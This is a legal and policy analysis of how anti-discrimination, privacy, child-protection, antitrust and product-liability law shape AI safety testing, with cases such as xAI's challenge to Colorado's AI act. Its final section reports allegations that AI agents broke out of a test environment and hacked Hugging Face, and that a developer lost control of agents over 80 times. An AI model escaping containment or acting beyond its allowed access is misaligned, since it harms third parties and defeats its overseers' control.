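Once someone complains, Title VII penalises an employer for an unjustified gap between groups. Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, went further by requiring companies to look for discrimination in advance. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Developers had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced those risks, and report to the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had discriminated. Each violation could carry a $20,000 penalty.

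Under the act, a company that met its documentation duties was also presumed to have used reasonable care. Testing its own system to find or prevent discrimination did not itself count as discrimination, and neither did using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The second exclusion became the centre of the legal fight.

Polis called the act complex and observed that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. The legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026 without fixing it, and on 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, and was too vague to follow. It also makes an equal protection argument that bears on bias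 correction: developers anxious to avoid disparate impact might overcorrect and so cause the discrimination that the act forbade. The act did not state how much correction would be enough. In xAI's account, a developer had to choose between carrying the full cost and risk of the duty and building a system that favoured certain groups, which the act's exclusion for diversity would protect.

The warning about overcorrection fairly describes how a nervous developer might respond to the figures in the table, but the claimed choice is less convincing. The exclusion covered only systems whose "sole purpose" was to expand a pool, and a general chatbot or a CV ranker has other purposes. For those systems, the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered unlawful treatment of anyone, so a developer that lowered the cut-off for women would have been discriminating against men. On this reading,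 the act prohibited that crude correction but allowed the redesign. The act did not make this clear, though, and a company facing $20,000 per violation might not have wanted to rely on it.

xAI also makes a point about overlap. Federal and state law already forbade intentional discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, and xAI offers those laws as a less restrictive way to reach the same end. Intentional discrimination is only part of what the 2024 act covered, however, and a screener that penalises career gaps usually involves no intent at all.

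On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex, and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. It reasons that to prevent disparate impact, a developer must count outcomes by race and sex and change the system if the counts are uneven. The state is therefore making private companies act on race and sex, which the Constitution allows a government to do only with a very strong justification. The clause binds governments and not private firms, so the complaint challenges what Colorado requires of companies. A company that voluntarily rebalances its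 software is instead subject to Title VII.

This argument would be hard to limit to Colorado. Title VII also makes employers liable for unintentional disparate impact, which gives them the same reason to count outcomes by group. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, though it warned against remedies that amount to racial quotas. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, but applicants can still sue. A Denver employer may therefore be sued for causing disparate impact in the same year that the federal government argues a duty to prevent it is unconstitutional.

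No judge has ruled on the argument in this case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement on 27 April by approving a joint proposal from the parties. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's note, xAI agreed in return to hold back its full request for an injunction until a 28-day period after Colorado finished its rules, and the attorney general's pause also covers investigations. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that the state can't later penalise violations committed up to the fourteenth day after the court rules on the injunction. HR Dive (2026) says the 28 days run from new rules or replacement legislation, and that xAI could file an amended complaint instead.

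The legislature then replaced the act with SB 26-189, introduced on 1 May and signed by Polis on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the new law removes the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies instead on the state's existing discrimination laws. The new law also removes the presumption of reasonable care and the duties to disclose evaluation methods and steps taken against bias. Some firms had already prepared for the old duties.

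According to Mills, the suit was still continuing in October, after the law it challenged had been repealed. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggests that the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, since they centered on the discrimination provisions. McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement law too. Their case would be weaker, because a duty to send notices and explanations doesn't require anyone to count outcomes by race or sex. The free speech argument against compelled disclosure would hold up better than the equal protection argument.

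Replacing the 2024 act with SB 26-189 changed a developer's incentive to test more than it changed discrimination law. Under the 2024 act, a company that never tested its screener was arguably failing to use reasonable care, even if no one had complained. Under SB 26-189, a company can skip testing without breaching the act and wait to see whether a rejected applicant sues. A careful company pays for the test, finds the 0.70 and then has to choose a correction that will hold up in court.

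### How much room the law leaves for correction

Several legal scholars think that this company faces much less legal risk than the litigation suggests. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that courts and critics often wrongly assume that any attention to race in building a model discriminates against white people and needs the special justification that affirmative action does. Designers make many choices in building a model, and they can consider race in some of them without treating anyone worse because of it. On this view, most ordinary debiasing does not have to meet the test in *Ricci*.

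*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that for most prediction problems, a developer can build many models that are about equally accurate but treat particular people and groups differently. If two versions of the screener predict job performance equally well and one has a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.70, the employer can choose the fairer one without losing accuracy. The article, written partly by staff of the civil rights research group Upturn, concludes that companies in fields such as hiring and credit should have a legal duty to search for such models, which is close to the duty that Colorado dropped. EPIC likewise describes the repealed duties as important safety and testing requirements, and it does not cite the conflict that xAI and the Justice Department allege as a reason for repealing them.

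Court decisions give this position some support. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's new admissions policy. Its criteria were race-neutral, but officials had adopted them partly in the hope of admitting a more diverse class. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The company does much the same when it drops career gaps, since it is choosing a neutral rule with its effect on groups in mind.

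However, in July 2025 the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal funding that choosing neutral criteria in order to advantage a protected group can be unlawful. That could apply to the company's decision to remove career gaps. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had held unanimously in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that majority-group plaintiffs don't have to prove more than other plaintiffs to bring a Title VII claim. The ruling makes it easier for the two men who lost their places to sue, but they would still have to show that the company removed career gaps because of their sex.

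The scholars seem to have the stronger argument about existing case law, at least for changes that apply one rule to everybody. Their position is weaker as a prediction, because both articles rely on precedents that the current Justice Department is trying to narrow. A developer can lower its risk by recording why career gaps poorly predicted job performance before it stops using them, and by testing the new version on a later group of applicants.

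## Safety work restricted by privacy, criminal and competition law

A company that documents its design choices and retests on later applicants accumulates records about people, which the GDPR discourages. Other safety work also conflicts with laws written for different purposes. Privacy law limits how long a developer can keep logs and how closely it can monitor its users. Testing whether a model produces child abuse images can be a crime, and competition law restricts what rival developers may agree about safety. The severity of each conflict depends mostly on whether the opposing law has an exception that covers the work.

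### Keeping logs

The AI Act will require the CV screener to log its operation automatically, so that someone can later work out what went wrong. The company and the city must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the GDPR, an employer may keep data that identifies applicants only as long as it needs the data, and applicants can ask for erasure. Even an entry without a name (applicant 4417, score 62, version 3.1) is personal data while the city can look up who applicant 4417 is.

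The two laws are largely compatible for those six months. The right to erasure does not apply where EU or national law requires an organisation to keep the data, and the AI Act's minimum retention period does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. If a rejected applicant asks the city after two months to delete everything, the city can keep the log entry. It can usually keep her CV for a while too, because she has two months to raise a discrimination claim and three more to sue, and the GDPR lets an employer keep what it needs to defend itself.

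| Record | Rule | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Screener's logs, Germany | AI Act, from December 2027 | At least six months |
| Rejected applicant's CV, Germany | GDPR | As long as needed, often about six months |
| Job applications, Denver | Federal civil rights rules | At least one year |
| Developer's compliance records, Colorado | SB 26-189 | Three years |
| Technical file | AI Act | Ten years after the product goes on sale |

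Suppose the company wants to keep logs for two years, because a slow drift in the scores shows up only over several hiring rounds. No law requires it to keep them beyond six months, so after that the exception for legal duties no longer applies, and the company must show that it needs identifiable data for that long. It could remove the applicant codes, but then it couldn't connect a later complaint to a score. A rival that deletes its logs after six months complies with both laws and has much less to justify.

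Graux and colleagues find a harder problem when personal data has become part of a model, because it is then unclear how developers should handle requests to access, correct or erase it. If the company trained the screener on old CVs, deleting one from its files doesn't remove whatever the model learned from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

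A court can also override a deletion policy. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing the company for copyright infringement, suspected that these conversations held evidence. In May 2025, Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws required deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered its free and most paid consumer plans, its Team plan and most business customers who use its API. It exempted enterprise and education customers, and those whose contracts provided that OpenAI stored nothing.

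The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have relied on a separate exception for legal claims, but it would have had to argue that a copyright suit in New York made it necessary to keep every European's deleted chats. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said that it was complying because it must follow the law, and that it was challenging the order.

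MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed to let OpenAI resume deleting chats from 26 September, apart from those from certain accounts. OpenAI still had to keep the older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. That exception suggests that European privacy law had some influence on the deal. For about four months before the deal, though, OpenAI had no obvious way to satisfy both legal systems. Opponents in a lawsuit can also use logs that a developer keeps for safety, which gives the developer a reason to keep fewer.

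### Watching conversations for danger

Makers of chatbots also look for signs that a user is suicidal, is planning to hurt someone or is a child. Since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The threat of negligence suits gives developers another reason to look for these signs. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages and that nobody had stepped in.

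In Europe, a message about suicidal thoughts is health data, which is special category data, so a developer needs an exception to analyse such messages to identify people at risk. One exception is explicit consent, but the people most in need of help may not give it. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A lawyer could argue that this covers someone in an acute crisis, but it would be harder to argue that it covers scanning everyone else's messages to find that person.

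Companies have withheld or changed several such features in the EU:

- In 2017 Facebook expanded a tool that scanned posts for signs of suicidal intent and alerted human reviewers, who could contact the emergency services. It left out the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU regulator, raised concerns in 2019 and urged it to consult public health authorities. Facebook brought a narrower version to Europe in 2020, for moderating harmful posts.
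- In December 2020, EU confidentiality rules for telephone calls began to cover online messaging. Facebook stopped scanning Messenger in the EU for known child abuse images, while Google and Microsoft carried on scanning their own services. Reports from the EU to the American clearing house for such material fell by more than half over the following months. Lawmakers passed a temporary exception in 2021 and later extended it to April 2026.
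- In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from people's behaviour whether they were under 18. It told EU users that they would get the feature some weeks later because of regional requirements.

Data protection authorities have objected to both too much monitoring and too little. The European Data Protection Supervisor, commenting on the Messenger exception, held that even voluntary scanning by a private company interferes with the confidentiality of messages. In 2023, Italy's authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app didn't check ages, and it later fined the company €5 million. It also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly for the same reason. The European Data Protection Board tried to reconcile these aims in 2025. It accepted age checks but wanted companies to use the least intrusive method available and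 to avoid any that would let them identify, locate or track people.

The conflict between safety work and privacy law seems most serious after the software has detected a worrying message. If a chatbot responds by showing a crisis line, nobody else learns what the user wrote, and the developer can defend the response under the GDPR fairly easily. Passing the message to a moderator, a parent or the police is much harder to defend, because it discloses health data without consent and a false alarm could send officers to the home of someone who was drafting a novel.

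These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can blame European law for the absence of a feature it hadn't finished or didn't want to pay for. Firms also hold back where the GDPR doesn't apply. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

### Testing for child sexual abuse material

The July amendments to the AI Act added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent. The European Parliament explains that suppliers may not put such systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against generating this material. Fines for breaching one of the Act's bans can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for most violations involving high-risk systems.

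A supplier would normally show that a safeguard works by trying to defeat it. Here, a successful attempt produces images that are a crime to create or possess in most countries, whatever the tester's motive. These laws are largely national, so a developer needs to know its legal position in every country where its staff work.

The UK has gone furthest towards solving this. In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers in its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already let ministers authorise tests to investigate AI tools that generate child abuse images, and the new clauses let them create defences to the relevant offences through regulations. In *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a letter to another peer, Home Office minister Hanson explains that the defence also covers testing for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the UK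 government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers would designate the testers, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had asked for something like this. Its *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) describes how testers risked committing an offence if they accidentally created an illegal image. The IWF also counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, some campaigners wanted the government to go further, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, careless developers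 can choose not to apply.

The defence is limited to designated bodies because otherwise an offender could claim to be a researcher. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the minister presenting it to the House of Lords as a defence for "authorised persons". A small developer, however, will have to get itself designated or pay somebody who is.

American federal law on child pornography makes no general exception for research or safety testing. It gives a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but this would not cover a company testing systematically. The law on wholly synthetic images is unsettled. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" child pornography, and Congress replaced it with narrower provisions the next year. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge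 of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images but allowed charges of producing and distributing them to proceed. The government appealed. The dismissal rested on a right to possess obscene material in one's own home, which would not protect a company's staff at the office.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others signed principles, drawn up by the child safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human, that commit them to stress-testing models for this kind of misuse. Prosecutors have little reason to charge a company that tests in good faith and reports what it finds, but its employees depend on prosecutors' restraint. This is the clearest of the conflicts described here, and a narrow statutory defence would remove most of it.

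### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and needed government support.

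The argument for labs agreeing to slow down together is that a lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Such an agreement could conflict with section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

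Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs seek an injunction and treble damages and rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not internal documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. As proof of intent, they cite an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days after the essay, that his company would not wait for an exemption.

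Careful companies could learn from this not to ask in public whether something is legal, since the question became part of the case. The allegation may still fail, because the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and applauding a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to do anything. Their strongest evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though its weight would depend heavily on what they were working on.

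The plaintiffs accept more than the headlines suggest. As Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains, they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. The legal risk grows with what the labs agree on:

| What the labs do | Position under US antitrust law |
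|---|---|
| One lab delays its own model | Lawful |
| Several labs ask Congress for safety rules | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Labs share safety research or warnings about attacks | Usually lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Labs adopt a common safety standard | Courts weigh its effects, including whether it shuts out rivals |
| Labs agree how fast to improve their models | Greatest risk, even if the motive is safety |

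Safety is a weak defence to the competition claims in the last row because of a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, leaving that question to Congress. Regulators also have reason to distrust rivals who agree to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

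That history shaped the reaction in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), giving his personal opinion, said that companies seeking regulation and an exemption together were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, though Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

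Most of the experts on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all and cited the engineers' case. The Chamber chose the panel and published their answers anonymously, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how common they are among antitrust experts.

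Guidance of this kind has a precedent in a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies to work from case law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests, which fits the middle rows of the table. All of this offers little reassurance to labs that want to agree on how fast to develop AI, and a business review letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

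The companies have since moved towards acting alone or through the government. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it could do without anyone's permission. Amodei also outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. If Congress set such limits, they would bind every lab without any agreement between rivals, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. President Trump has rejected calls for this kind of regulation.

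## Safety records as evidence in liability cases

The subscribers who sued the AI labs over the slowdown based their case on the companies' public statements. Lawyers for someone harmed by a product usually want the company's internal documents, and the laws described so far make a careful developer write many of those. Any of them can turn up in a lawsuit brought under a different law from the one that required it.

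The CV company tested its screener for the AI Act and found that it passes women at 0.70 times the rate of men. A woman rejected by a Denver employer that uses the screener can sue the employer under Title VII. Her lawyer can subpoena the company's test results, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents, even from outsiders. The results show the gap that she has to prove. If they also show that the company had a fairer version and didn't release it, she has evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. If the employer had used a rival's untested screener, there would be no test results to subpoena. She could still reconstruct the gap from the employer's hiring records, but at greater expense.

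### How the EU directive uses a developer's files

The EU's revised product liability directive covers injuries and not lost jobs, so an app that calculates insulin doses makes a better example here than hiring software. Suppose the app recommends far too much insulin to a man with diabetes, who collapses and needs hospital treatment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers his claim if the company first marketed the app after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day. The claim would run as follows:

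1. He gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as his glucose readings and the dose that the app displayed.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the app is defective. It presumes the same if he shows that the app breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
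4. If the app is defective and his injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the one caused the other.
5. If the technology is so complex that he still faces excessive difficulty, the court presumes whichever of the two he can't prove, provided he shows that it is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a legal commentary, describes the disclosure right as the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure.

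AI Act files matter mainly at the second and third steps. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices, the company will hold a technical file with its risk analysis and test results. If the file shows that the app was less accurate than the company declared, it helps the patient establish a breach of safety rules. If it shows careful tests at his dose range, it is probably the company's best evidence in rebuttal.

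A company with no file can't withhold test results it never produced, so the presumption about undisclosed evidence may not apply. The patient would have to argue instead that the company broke mandatory safety rules by not running the tests. That argument is good if the AI Act requires the tests, but it fails if no law does. The patient has a weaker argument if the company ran the tests but documented them poorly, because a court might not regard a documentation duty as protection against low blood sugar.

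Few defences remain. A manufacturer can show that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, as most defects in an app do. It can show that the defect resulted from obeying the law, but the AI Act doesn't specify how to calculate a dose. Finally, it can show that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough, and a company whose research uncovers a new kind of flaw in an app it still controls will probably lose this defence for later injuries unless it fixes the flaw. Member states may also abolish the defence for certain products.

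All of this works through national law, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* notes that Austria had not finished transposing the directive.

The rejected job applicant would have gained more from a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022. A negotiating text from the Council of the European Union describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and burden of proof for fault-based claims over AI. Under the Commission's proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, even before the applicant sued, if she had already asked for the evidence and been refused. If the provider or user defied the order, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care. It would also have presumed a causal link between a proven fault and the system's output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October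 2025. DLA Piper attributes the failure mainly to differences between national legal systems, and no replacement has been proposed.

In Germany, a person who suspects that an employer's software discriminated against her has to rely on a combination of older laws. The GDPR lets her ask how the software reached its result, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2025 that the answer must explain the procedure actually used. German equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. Neither law lets her demand the company's bias tests.

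### What an internal test proves in an American court

In the United States, a company's safety records can show not only that a product was dangerous but also that the company knew. That knowledge supports a claim that the company negligently failed to warn, and a jury can add punitive damages if the company consciously ignored the danger. For example, Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could leak after a rear impact at about 20 miles per hour. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

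Developers have some protection. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Lawyers' advice is privileged, though a company can't make a safety test privileged merely by sending it to a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. Most federal courts have declined to recognise a general privilege for a company's criticism of itself.

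Outsiders can create such records too. One reader of *The 6D effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the power of a single written warning, suggested emailing companies about risks so that a later class action could show the companies had ignored the information.

### Whether liability discourages testing

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that American tort law penalises voluntary safety research. The victim of a toxic chemical must produce scientific evidence linking it to the illness, but the manufacturer is best placed to do that research. A manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability, while one that does may produce evidence against itself.

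Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive can be. The insulin app has a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw that would cause €1 million of injuries. A test that would certainly find the flaw costs €40,000, and fixing it costs €200,000. Skipping the test leaves expected injuries of €200,000 (a fifth of €1 million). Testing, and fixing the flaw if it exists, costs €40,000 plus a fifth of €200,000, or €80,000. Society gains €120,000 on average if the company tests. What the company does depends on the rule:

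| Who pays for the injuries | Company's cost if it skips the test | Company's cost if it tests and fixes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, only for flaws it knew about | €0 | €80,000 | Skip |
| The company, always (strict liability) | €200,000 | €80,000 | Test |
| The company, if caught breaching a duty to test, with a 50% chance of being caught | €100,000 | €80,000 | Test |
| The company, always, but it has only €300,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 | Skip |

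Under the first rule, the company saves €80,000 by not testing. If the fix were imperfect and left €100,000 of injuries, a company that tested would have to pay for those too, because its records would show that it knew, and its expected cost would rise to €100,000. Strict liability and a duty to test both make testing the less expensive choice, but in this example only if the company expects to pay for at least 40% of the injuries it causes. A start-up with less than €400,000 to lose would still skip the test under strict liability. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi, 2020) finds that this kind of firm always investigates less than would be best for society, although it investigates more when it thinks its product is risky.

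The argument behind the table comes from Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and *Liability for Unknown Risks*, by Faure, Visscher and Weber, sets out its logic. Under strict liability, the company bears every cost of an accident and every cost of research, so it does research exactly when the research is worth doing. Under negligence, the company has less reason to learn more if courts judge it only on what it already knew, but courts can restore that reason by counting a failure to investigate as carelessness.

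More testing is not always better. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), moderate care costs 3 and cuts expected accident losses from 15 to 10, so it is worth taking. High care costs another 3 but cuts expected losses by only 2 more, so a good rule would not require it.

Economists have found that liability and insurance can lead companies to seek either too much or too little information about their legal position and risks. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, showed that negligence rules can make companies seek too much advice about their liability, since a company that learns the required standard and just meets it pays no damages. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that a company may prefer to buy insurance without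 first investigating its risk, because it might learn that it belongs in a category that costs more to insure. According to Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, even strict liability can lead a seller to test too little if it fears that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result.

Disclosure rules create a related problem. In the model of Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, a company can pay to learn $h$, the harm its product is likely to cause. Its profit is $\pi(h)$ when buyers know $h$. If the law makes it publish whatever it finds, testing is worth

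$$E[\pi(h)] - \pi(E[h])$$

to the company: the average profit once buyers know the truth, minus the profit when everyone assumes average harm. If the company can keep bad news quiet, testing is worth

$$E[\max(\pi(h), \pi_N)] - \pi_N$$

where $\pi_N$ is the profit of a company that stays silent. Buyers distrust silence, but they can't tell whether the company is hiding something or never tested. Suppose profit is 100 for a product that buyers know is safe, 40 for one they know is dangerous, 65 if they assume an average and 55 if the company is silent, and that safe and dangerous products are equally common. Testing is then worth 5 under compulsory disclosure and 22.5 under voluntary disclosure. Compulsory disclosure therefore produces fewer tests, and buyers learn more from each one. Either rule can be better overall, and the same holds when companies are liable only for negligence.

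Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect if buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk. That is a strong assumption for insulin, because someone who knew of the flaw would check the dose, and no payment fully makes up for a coma.

Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, requiring disclosure would be the right policy. The AI Act attempts something similar for high-risk systems by requiring both testing and documentation. Colorado's SB 26-189, which requires disclosure but not testing, is closer to the case that worries them, in which companies decide how much to test.

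### Evidence from chemicals, factories and hospitals

When Wagner wrote, more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, as the theory predicts, but so could the cost of the research or weak regulation at the time. Wagner concedes that ignorance may protect manufacturers less when a product causes immediate harm, because the victim can establish the cause more easily. By that reasoning, the maker of an insulin app has less to gain from ignorance than the maker of a screening tool whose bias no single applicant can see.

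Environmental law offers a closer comparison. From 1993 many American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, reduced penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves, or did both. Supporters expected companies to audit more as a result. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed keeping audits secret, but in 1995 it adopted its own policy of reducing penalties.

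- The National Conference of State Legislatures (1998), in *State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies*, surveyed manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws and found no clear difference in how much they audited.
- A 1995 survey by the accountants Price Waterhouse found that the few larger companies without audits mostly saw no need for them, and ranked confidentiality among their least important reasons.
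- Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, compiled data on self-reporting under the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity for what they reported.
- Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

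Companies chose whether to report, so the last result may partly reflect better managers. Still, the studies support relief from penalties more than they support secrecy, and suggest that companies report violations more readily when they expect an inspection.

In the United States, a 2005 federal law makes the reports that a hospital prepares for an approved patient safety organisation privileged, while the patient's own medical record remains available to a court. In 2019 the health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals and found that 59% worked with such an organisation. About 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent harm, but this is their own opinion, and there was no comparison group. In 2012 the same office reviewed cases of harm to Medicare patients and found that hospitals' reporting systems had missed 86% of them, mostly because staff didn't think the events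 were reportable rather than because they feared lawsuits.

Openness does not always lead to more lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010). Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop.

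### Current cases against AI developers

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July attack in which AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and making deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on OpenAI's records and statements. It alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

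A claim that a company broke its own safety policy would trouble any careful developer, since a company without a policy can't break one. California has partly fixed this problem with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. California must persuade a judge to compel disclosure, whereas an EU court hearing an injury claim could presume a defect if a company withheld evidence the court had ordered it to disclose.

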